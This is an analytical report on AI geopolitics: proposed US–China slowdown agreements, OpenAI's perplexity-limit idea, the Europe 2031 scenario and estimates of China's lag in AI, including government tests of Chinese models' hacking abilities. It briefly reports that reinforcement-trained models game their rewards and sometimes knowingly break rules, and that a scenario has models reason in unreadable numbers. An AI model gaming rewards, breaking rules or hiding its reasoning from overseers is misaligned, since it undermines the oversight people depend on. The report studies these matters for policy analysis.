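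*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter agreement that would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while leaving today's AI in use. The AI Futures Project expects a permanent pause to break down and thinks a longer pause would give secret projects more time.

### Whether the two countries would sign and keep it

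The United States would sign Plan A because it could not slow down alone without letting China catch up. China would sign because it was losing and would prefer an enforced tie to second place. This answers Peter Salib's objection that Beijing will never accept permanent inferiority. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will feel desperate enough to sign. It puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign.

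A long American lead gives China a reason to sign an agreement but makes Washington less willing, and a short lead does the opposite. Both will want an agreement at the same time only if they share another fear, most likely of war or of losing control of AI. Kokotajlo notes that a country's AI could turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. Whether the two governments come to believe this may matter more than the exact length of the lead.

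The same critic complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree. Governments might hesitate to give a rival so much power over their economies if disputes are settled this way. The critic also worries about surveillance, because governments could see almost all use of AI. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about 6% of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025, would run under the strictest promise not to keep users' data. The team says the plan would still work with much more private use.

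Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a more serious objection. Compute keeps growing during the slowdown, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement five times faster. If the agreement failed in 2033, a process that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day, and rivals might not have time to react.

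Governments might also choose not to react to a breach. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres after a breach, because it would then lose its own and fall further behind. By 2040 the United States would have less than twice China's compute, but if both sides lost their new data centres, the United States would have ten times as much. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI punish breaches automatically. It also suggests limiting the growth of compute at first and letting software improve slowly, since governments could add chips later more easily than they could destroy them.

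Europe has a small part in the agreement. Astral Codex Ten expects other countries to join as observers without a real vote, because they can't do much with AI on their own. It says that every important chip company is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Plan A would need the Netherlands' help to control the chip supply, but the Netherlands has not behaved like a client state over ASML's work in China. Forethought points out that if Europe did reach the frontier, Washington might have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's data centres after a breach.

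### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a simpler arrangement among AI companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit over time. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

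They suggested using perplexity as a common measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Calculating the score takes little computing power, and companies can compare results as long as they all use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into fragments.

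Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. Rendall and colleagues warn that models trained this way often find unintended ways to earn their rewards, and sometimes knowingly break rules to do so. A limit on perplexity could therefore encourage one of the methods that make AI hard to control.

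## The warning that Europe will lose its say

In the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China decide how fast AI may advance, and Europe joins later. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario by mostly European authors, describes what could become of the EU if others go on making such decisions. It runs from January 2025 to March 2031. By the end, the EU has little left to bargain with except the chip-machine maker ASML, and Washington demands control of that too.

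Daan Juijn directs research at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank. His co-authors include Stan van Baarsen, who helped write the Dutch national AI plan, and Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank. The journalist Tom Chivers turned their scenario into a story. According to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), the group took no money from the AI industry and has no profit motive. Two members do work in the industry, though. Judith Dada invests in start-ups as a partner in a venture capital fund, and Michiel Bakker is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Google could gain from the group's recommendation that Europe build data centres with American companies.

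### From DeepSeek's R1 to a wave of ransomware

The story's main character is Caroline Dubois, a young French official in the European Commission's trade department. She exchanges messages with Christian Vogt, a German friend who runs an AI company in San Francisco. Both are fictional, but the authors say that everything else in the story up to June 2026 happened.

According to Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), Europe misjudged how fast AI would advance, how much it would change and how easily Europe could catch up. In January 2025 officials in Brussels take DeepSeek's R1 as proof that a good model needs few chips, although DeepSeek's own chief executive says a lack of chips is his main problem. In February the EU announces a €200 billion AI fund, most of it existing money and hoped-for private investment. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints in August, Caroline's colleagues conclude AI is a bubble.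 Few of them can test this for themselves, because the Commission in effect bars its staff from using Claude or ChatGPT on their work devices.

In April 2026 Anthropic gives a small group of partners early access to Claude Mythos, so that they can repair their software before others learn to attack it. The group includes no company or government from the EU. Anthropic later wants to admit about seventy more organisations, many of them European, and the White House objects. In June the American president signs an executive order on new frontier models. In the paper's interpretation, Washington can now choose which "trusted partners" use a model before its release.

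The invented part begins in August 2026. France and Germany put more money into European AI and support a law requiring all critical public-sector systems to run on European cloud services and AI by 2032. In the summer of 2027 a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that is as good at hacking as Mythos. Criminals use it to lock hospitals, universities and local governments out of their computers and demand ransoms. Organisations that have already switched to European suppliers suffer most, because European AI is far behind at defending against such attacks. Those that kept an American supplier do better, but they get the best defensive models two to six months after American customers.

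The United States and China then both severely restrict open-weight frontier models. Caroline's colleagues are relieved that the attacks will ease off, but few of them notice that Europe has lost its main alternative to renting American AI.

The timing of the ransomware wave is cautious, since Anthropic expected in April 2026 that open models could match Mythos within six to twelve months. The purchasing law in the story is harsher than what the EU has proposed. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the proposed package would create four tiers of requirements, with the strictest for the most sensitive public services. Most public bodies would therefore have more freedom to keep American security software than they do in the story, but the most sensitive services, which need the best defences, would have the least.

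### From rationing to the ultimatum

In the story, AI companies everywhere are short of compute by May 2028 because ASML cannot build its EUV machines fast enough. Washington wants to stop China from making more chips, so it tells the Dutch government that ASML must stop selling and servicing older machines there. The Dutch refuse and seek support. The Commission backs them, but several member states fear American retaliation, and Japan and South Korea stay out of it. Washington then threatens to use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology, and the Dutch give in and get nothing in return. Anthropic's real proposal to end the servicing of such machines in China would require a similar demand on the Dutch government.

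Later that year the best models start to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. They become much more capable, but nobody can read their reasoning any more. The American economy grows by 3.8% and Europe's by 1.6%, although both have roughly the same models. In the scenario, the gap comes from American ownership of the AI companies, faster adoption in the United States, and European labour rules that slow reorganisation.

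In April 2029 Washington starts to ration frontier AI by country. Close allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, keep full access, while China, Russia and Iran get none. Most of Europe falls into a middle group of about a hundred countries, which together may use at most 25% of what each American company can supply. European customers alone had been using nearly that much and must now share it with some eighty other countries, so their supply falls by about half. The rule resembles the Biden administration's chip framework of January 2025, but it limits the use of models rather than the purchase of chips.

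To retaliate, the Commission proposes suspending American AI companies' intellectual property rights and blocking American takeovers, rather than imposing tariffs on American cloud services, which would only raise the price of AI that European companies already struggle to get. Too few member states vote in favour. The Netherlands, which still has full access, opposes the proposal, as does Ireland. Poland and the Baltic states oppose it because they fear Russia.

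In the scenario for 2030, the leading American AI company, called Atlas, is worth $13 trillion and wants factories for building robots. It offers to buy Germany's biggest carmaker, which is nearly bankrupt and worth €18 billion. Berlin blocks the sale, and within three days the White House announces steep tariffs on European cars. Three weeks later the two sides agree on a "partnership" that leaves Atlas in charge. American groups go on to buy European makers of robots, aircraft and precision tools. Tax revenue falls as welfare costs rise, France spends over 12% of its budget on its debt, and Chinese funds lend to Portugal, Greece and Spain.

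By March 2031, Washington fears that Europe will drift towards China and take ASML with it. It demands a controlling vote over what ASML makes and who may buy its products. In return, it offers new investment and a yearly payment to every European citizen, starting at perhaps €100. If the EU refuses, it will lose all access to American AI. Beijing threatens to review its exports of rare earths if the Dutch accept. Six European leaders fly to Washington but cannot agree, and the story ends before they decide.

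### The five links in the chain

The story needs five things to be true:

1. AI transforms economies within years rather than decades.
2. Only frontier models are good enough to keep a country competitive.
3. Europe cannot build such models itself.
4. Open-weight models that could replace them disappear.
5. The supplier uses Europe's dependence against it.

The table shows how two imaginary readers might judge the claims. Each percentage is the chance that a claim is true if all the claims above it are, so multiplying a reader's percentages gives the chance that every claim is true, even though the claims affect one another.

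| Claim | Confident reader | Doubtful reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms economies within years | 90% | 60% |
| Only frontier models will do | 80% | 50% |
| Europe cannot build them | 95% | 85% |
| Open-weight substitutes disappear | 70% | 30% |
| The supplier uses access as a weapon | 80% | 50% |
| **All five** | **38%** | **4%** |

The confident reader finds every claim likely but still concludes that the whole story probably won't happen. The two readers never differ by more than 40 percentage points on a single claim, yet the confident reader thinks the whole story is ten times as likely as the other does. The confident reader should therefore be willing to pay ten times as much for fully effective protection against it, though even a 4% chance of ruin justifies some insurance.

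Multiplying all five probably understates the danger a little. If only the very best models will do, an open-weight model some months behind is no substitute, even if nobody bans it. The ban therefore matters only if open-weight models get close to the frontier, as Kimi K3 did in July 2026. Europe could also suffer some of the harm without all five. For example, a supplier that cut off access for a month would do damage even if open-weight models still existed.

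On the other hand, the commenter pmanen on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that the story also holds only if AI stops short of superintelligence. AI has to become powerful enough to ruin countries that lack the best models, but not so powerful that it creates abundance and makes their competition irrelevant.

### The American order of June 2026

*Europe 2031* appeared a day before the US government blocked foreigners' access to a frontier model, according to TechDefused, a technology news site. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported.

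Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying with the order. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government acted under export-control law, citing national security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of those powers in this way. According to Anthropic, officials were worried that the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for finding software flaws could be bypassed. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. In a statement quoted by LBC, it argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

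The restrictions lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, after a review that Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said that evening that it would start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

In Juijn and colleagues' scenario, Washington does not restrict access by country until April 2029. The episode proved them right about Washington's power, since it could take a frontier model away from all its allies overnight and no European government had a say. Data centres in Europe would not have helped, because Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to withdraw the models from "all users in all regions".

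But Washington did not use the order to pressure Europe. It demanded nothing from European governments in return for lifting the order, and it treated Dutch customers no worse than Japanese ones. Nor did the order ration scarce compute. In the story, American AI companies complain only in private and the restrictions stay, whereas Anthropic actually objected in public and its models were available again in under three weeks.

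The block also didn't show how much harm a long one would do. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), so few companies could have come to depend on it. If the episode raised the doubtful reader's estimate of the chance that Washington would use access as a weapon from 50% to 80%, the chance of the whole story would rise only from 4% to 6%, because the order is no evidence for the other four claims.

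### Whether Europe needs the best models

The most detailed criticism comes from Frederike Kaltheuner, who writes about European technology policy. She shares the authors' frustration with Brussels but thinks they have hidden a series of bets inside a gripping story. She says that within weeks of publication, people at closed-door policy meetings had stopped asking how Europe could become independent and instead agreed that it needed access to American frontier models, whatever it had to give up.

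Kaltheuner doubts that AI will spread through society as quickly as the story requires. She cites the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect even transformative technologies to spread slowly and unevenly. Adoption in the story is not fast everywhere, however. European companies often take years to reorganise around AI, while many American ones take months. The American timeline is the doubtful one, since most American businesses still do not use AI at all.

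She also questions whether frontier models will stay far enough ahead to matter. Other developers have recently matched new abilities within months, so the warning depends on AI-automated research breaking that pattern. Europe would gain from a better model only if the extra ability were worth the extra price. Suppose a frontier model saves a company €100, while an open-weight model saves it €80 and costs €10 to run. The open-weight model leaves the company €70 better off, so the frontier supplier can charge at most €30 before the company does better by switching. Without open-weight models, the supplier could charge almost €100, so their availability lowers prices even for companies that never use them.

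This makes the joint American and Chinese ban, which Kaltheuner calls a plot device, very important to the story. China spreads its AI abroad through open-weight models, so banning them would deprive Beijing of its best means of competing. Nobody could recall the models that people had already downloaded, though Kaltheuner accepts that these would lose their value if the frontier kept advancing quickly. In the scenario, Washington justifies the ban by national security and Beijing by social stability. A wave of AI-assisted crime might change Beijing's mind, but China would have to give up a policy that serves it well.

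Her broadest complaint is that the authors describe what Europe would lose by ignoring a real danger but not what it would lose by preparing for one that never comes. Europe could spend billions, weaken its labour protections and tie itself more closely to three American cloud companies because of a mistaken forecast. She is almost right that the authors say nothing about this. In an epilogue set in 2034, Caroline admits that leaders who took drastic action might have lost office to populists who undid it all. But Caroline is talking about political failure and never considers that AI itself might disappoint.

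The story's *About* page answers some of this in general terms. It says the story is not a prediction and that the plausibility of this kind of future matters more than the exact events. It also argues that Silicon Valley's forecasts have proved far more accurate than those of European sceptics. That is true of what AI can do, but less clearly true of its economic effects, which matter more for Kaltheuner's objections.

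Nicole Lemke of Interface, a European think tank, agrees with the warning on one point. In The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, she said that European policymakers had dismissed the idea of competing at the frontier without admitting how big a bet that was.

### Other stories the authors could have told

In *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sarah Weiler (2026) objects to the choice of story and says she thinks others would be just as plausible. In one of her alternatives, Europe weakens its environmental and labour standards to build huge data centres, but remains as exposed to American power as before. In another, advances at the frontier leak out so quickly that losing access to the newest American models hardly matters.

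Weiler says the authors chose their story because they accept competition between countries as inevitable. Someone else might see the main conflict as between a few very powerful companies and everybody else, and want Europe to work on slowing AI down. She worries that a moving story with a firm conclusion will discourage people from discussing such alternatives.

A commenter replied that a fire alarm is not a fire-safety report, and asked whether there had really been less discussion since the story came out. Weiler largely agreed that a story serves a different purpose from an analysis, but she expects many people to read only the story. Judith Dada wrote in her newsletter that she would love people to disagree.

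The authors also say that they deliberately left out most of AI's dangers. They see a serious chance that AI goes badly wrong, in the worst case causing human extinction, and believe that Europe can do little about it without bargaining power. Weiler answers that how Europe gets that power also matters. If new European data centres sped up AI development, they could increase the risks that the authors want Europe to reduce.

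Pmanen thinks the authors underestimate the bargaining power Europe already has. If AI is a race with one winner, a large market and good relations with both superpowers count for little. If it isn't, ASML should be Europe's strongest source of leverage, yet in the story it mainly attracts threats. The authors argue that the United States and its Taiwanese partners have enough EUV machines, and enough people who can maintain them, to hold out longer without ASML than Europe can without American AI. This is plausible for running existing chip factories but less convincing for building new ones, because in the authors' own story a shortage of ASML's machines is what limits the growth of compute.

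### Collapsed data-centre deals

Another objection is that some big American data-centre deals have collapsed, so the boom that leaves Europe behind may be partly an illusion. The paper anticipates this objection in its story, where Caroline's colleagues compare the circular deals between Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle to the financial products behind the 2008 crisis and conclude that there is no need to hurry. Meanwhile, American companies keep building. According to the paper, American AI compute grew from 17.3 GW in 2025 to 26.3 GW in June 2026. A cancelled deal reduces future growth but does not remove existing data centres. Europe has lost projects too. The cloud company Fluidstack abandoned a gigawatt-scale data centre near Paris, and OpenAI dropped a large one in Britain.

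A general crash would be more serious than a few failed deals. Kaltheuner cites warnings from the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, and wants European governments to prepare for one. But she expects that the large American technology companies would be the most likely to survive. A crash could delay the changes the authors describe and make frontier models less important for a time, but Europe might remain just as dependent on American suppliers.

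### Dependence without a cut-off

The Dutch foreign-policy institute Clingendael published its own scenario of European dependence in 2025, with a partly similar outcome. Capital and skilled workers leave Europe, its technology industry shrinks, and even ASML starts to struggle. But Clingendael is more concerned with what people believe. In its scenario, a few private companies or authoritarian governments decide what counts as true, and Dutch citizens gradually adopt foreign ideas about security, identity and acceptable behaviour. People oversee the AI in name only.

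This kind of harm could happen even if every European had access to the best American or Chinese model, and it might get worse the more they used it. Kaltheuner similarly worries about an economy that runs on a few American models, whose owners would set the prices, the terms of use and the safety rules. A guarantee of access would protect Europe against the rationing in *Europe 2031* but would not give Europeans any control over how the models behave.

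## How far Chinese models are behind

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American models on public sale. The estimates vary with the tests, the Chinese model chosen and the method used to convert scores into months. *Europe 2031* is frightening partly because it predicts that nobody else will keep up with the best American models. Anthropic's hope of a 12-to-24-month lead also depends on how fast China can follow.

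### Two ways to count the months

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability the follower has today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to match the leader's current ability. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that "the gap" usually means the backward-looking one, because the forward-looking one is a forecast.

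The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps differ when the leader speeds up. For example, the leader's best model might score 100 in January 2025, 110 in January 2026 and 130 in January 2027, while the follower gains a steady 10 points a year and reaches 110 in January 2027. The leader had 110 points a year earlier, so the backward-looking gap is 12 months. At 10 points a year, the follower reaches the leader's score of 130 in January 2029, so the forward-looking gap is 24 months.

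A year earlier, both gaps were 12 months if people expected the leader to keep its old pace. The leader's acceleration has since doubled its margin from 10 points to 20 but left the backward-looking gap unchanged. If AI-automated research speeds up American progress, the backward-looking gap, which is the usual measure, will be slow to reflect it.

Scores also rise in jumps from one model to the next, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an older American one. An analyst can measure the gap from the release of the American model that scored just below it, which makes the gap longer, or just above it, which makes the gap shorter. Drawing a smooth line through the scores avoids this choice but can hide a sudden change in the pace of progress.

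### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five equally weighted domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners have to work out how good the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

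p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success are the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, and they equal e to the power θ − δ, so adding a fixed amount to θ multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then converted ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds.

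OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 roughly 12 times the odds of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance at a task, GPT-5.5 has about 93%. If V4 Pro has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 99%, a difference that a short test would hardly reveal.

The individual results follow this pattern.

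| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

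To convert points into months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro most resembled, which was GPT-5, released by OpenAI about eight months earlier. The eight months measure how long ago OpenAI released a similar model, so DeepSeek could need more or less time than that to match GPT-5.5.

The gap also varies by subject, which a single overall score doesn't show. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 200 points higher than V4 Pro overall, but V4 Pro did better on all three mathematics benchmarks.

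### Why DeepSeek's own figures suggested two months

DeepSeek's technical report made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old. CAISI repeated DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test and got the same result, so the company had not necessarily misreported anything. The six-month difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's results came mostly from their choice of tests.

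V4 Pro did worse on tests missing from DeepSeek's report, including ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Two of these are not public. A developer can train a model for the kinds of question in a public test, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident (contamination). Either way, the model scores better on the test than on similar work it has not seen.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. The benchmarks could still have happened to favour American models. But Epoch AI, which works outside the government, gets a similar result. On its scale, V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0.

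The estimated lag also depends on which Chinese company is measured. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.0, between the best American scores of October and November 2025. Kimi K2.6 is therefore five to six months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months may be right for DeepSeek but a little too long for China as a whole.

### Epoch AI's seven months and four months

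The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks by a similar method. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. For each day from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model matched GPT-4 until May 2024.

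The September 2026 scores also show the forward-looking gaps for earlier American models that Chinese models have since matched. The table lists several American models that led the world when they came out, along with the first Chinese model that scored at least as high as each.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
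| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 |

The scores have margins of error of about two points, so any row could be off by a month or two. The table also leaves out the models that China had not yet matched. By 1 September, nearly six months after the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, no Chinese model had reached its score.

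Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is close to an estimate of China's lag as well. But the average gap was 8 points, and the American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would correspond to a lag of almost seven months.

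Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. To allow for the margin of error, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

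Part of the remaining month comes from the date Epoch AI counts from, which is the last day on which the leading model was no better than the Chinese one. Kimi K2.6 narrowly outscored GPT-5 Pro, which came out on 7 October 2025 and led until Gemini 3 Pro replaced it on 18 November. Counting from November makes Kimi K2.6's lag five months instead of more than six. The frontier also rose faster than its average rate that winter and spring, so it gained 8 points in less time than usual.

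Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Depending on the method, the same gap can be four, six, seven or eight and a half months. Two published estimates may therefore differ by two or three months even if the models have not changed.

### Why percentages say little

Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in 2026. The figure is based on Elo ratings from a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one. Under the Elo formula, a model that is *d* points ahead wins a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, which is about 56% for a 39-point lead.

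People therefore preferred the American model slightly more often than the Chinese one. The 2.7% lead adds no information, because Elo ratings have no natural zero and only the differences between them matter. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, the American model would still win 56% of the votes, but its lead would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. The 56% doesn't measure how many months behind the Chinese model is, or how the two compare on tasks too hard for voters to judge.

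News reports give other percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the performance gap measured by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily put the gap at about 3%. A series like this can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking if the tests stay the same, but the size of the gap depends on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 3% lower than GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and 55% lower in hacking.

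### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Many people thought that China had caught up, but 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested either vision or work as an agent, none tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among them. On a difficult mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI ran separately, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

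scaling01 calculated the gap from two indexes. On the one compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Agents and fairly short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability. For a company that wants an AI to write ordinary code, the shorter gap may be the more relevant one.

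scaling01 had to use a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 157.3, but that is still between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months stands.

The forward-looking gap was about twice as long. scaling01 estimated the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, at about 161 points and extended the trend in Chinese scores to that level. The trend reaches it in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. Moonshot's own faster trend reaches it in December 2026, after about eight and a half months. Both dates depend on the rough score for Mythos Preview, which could be anywhere from 158 to 166.

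### The gap in hacking

A lag of a few months matters most in hacking, which governments have also tested most closely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together a week after its announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests.

In the first test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, with partial credit for intermediate steps. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In the second test, models had to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed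 the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and had deliberately been built with a way in.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public versions would have helped an attacker less. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference between what criminals could do with the American models and with Kimi K3 was therefore smaller than the difference in the models' abilities.

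The two institutes had already tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That makes it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. UK AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in longer attacks. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

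Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer still. The company announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, a little over four months before GLM-5.3.

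GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than the six to twelve months Anthropic had forecast, and about a year before its counterpart in *Europe 2031*. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

The American frontier had moved past Mythos Preview by August, so a Chinese model that matched it that month was still behind. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

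An attacker may not need the best model. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party described break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports it cites, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, which was months behind the best models.

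### Estimates from October to December 2026

The two House committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume China was six months behind in hacking. Their report relies heavily on GLM-5.3, so it does not show that the gap has closed in other fields. In October the Washington think tank SCSP published a more general comparison in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It puts Fable 5 at 163 ECI points and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of about four months at the frontier's usual pace. SCSP also estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025.

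On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. This forecast need not conflict with SCSP's four months, because the gap grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3 was at the level that the American trend had reached in February 2026. If the trend had continued and no Chinese model had improved on Kimi K3, the backward-looking gap would have been almost ten months by early December. A new Chinese release could then have halved it immediately.

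CNAS's wide range of three to twelve months covers much of this variation. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the CNAS report, appeared in September, so the CNAS estimate is slightly older than those of SCSP and Ahmed.

### Unreleased models

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies may have better ones they haven't released. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview, which the company announced six weeks later. If that version was as good as the later one, it was about two months ahead of any model on public sale, since the first of those to reach a similar ECI score was GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April.

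The gap between products on sale is the right one to measure for a hospital or a software company. The best model inside each company matters more for military power or AI-automated research, and by that measure the American lead could be a month or two longer than the public estimates. But Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and nobody has published a comparison. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add another month to the real gap.

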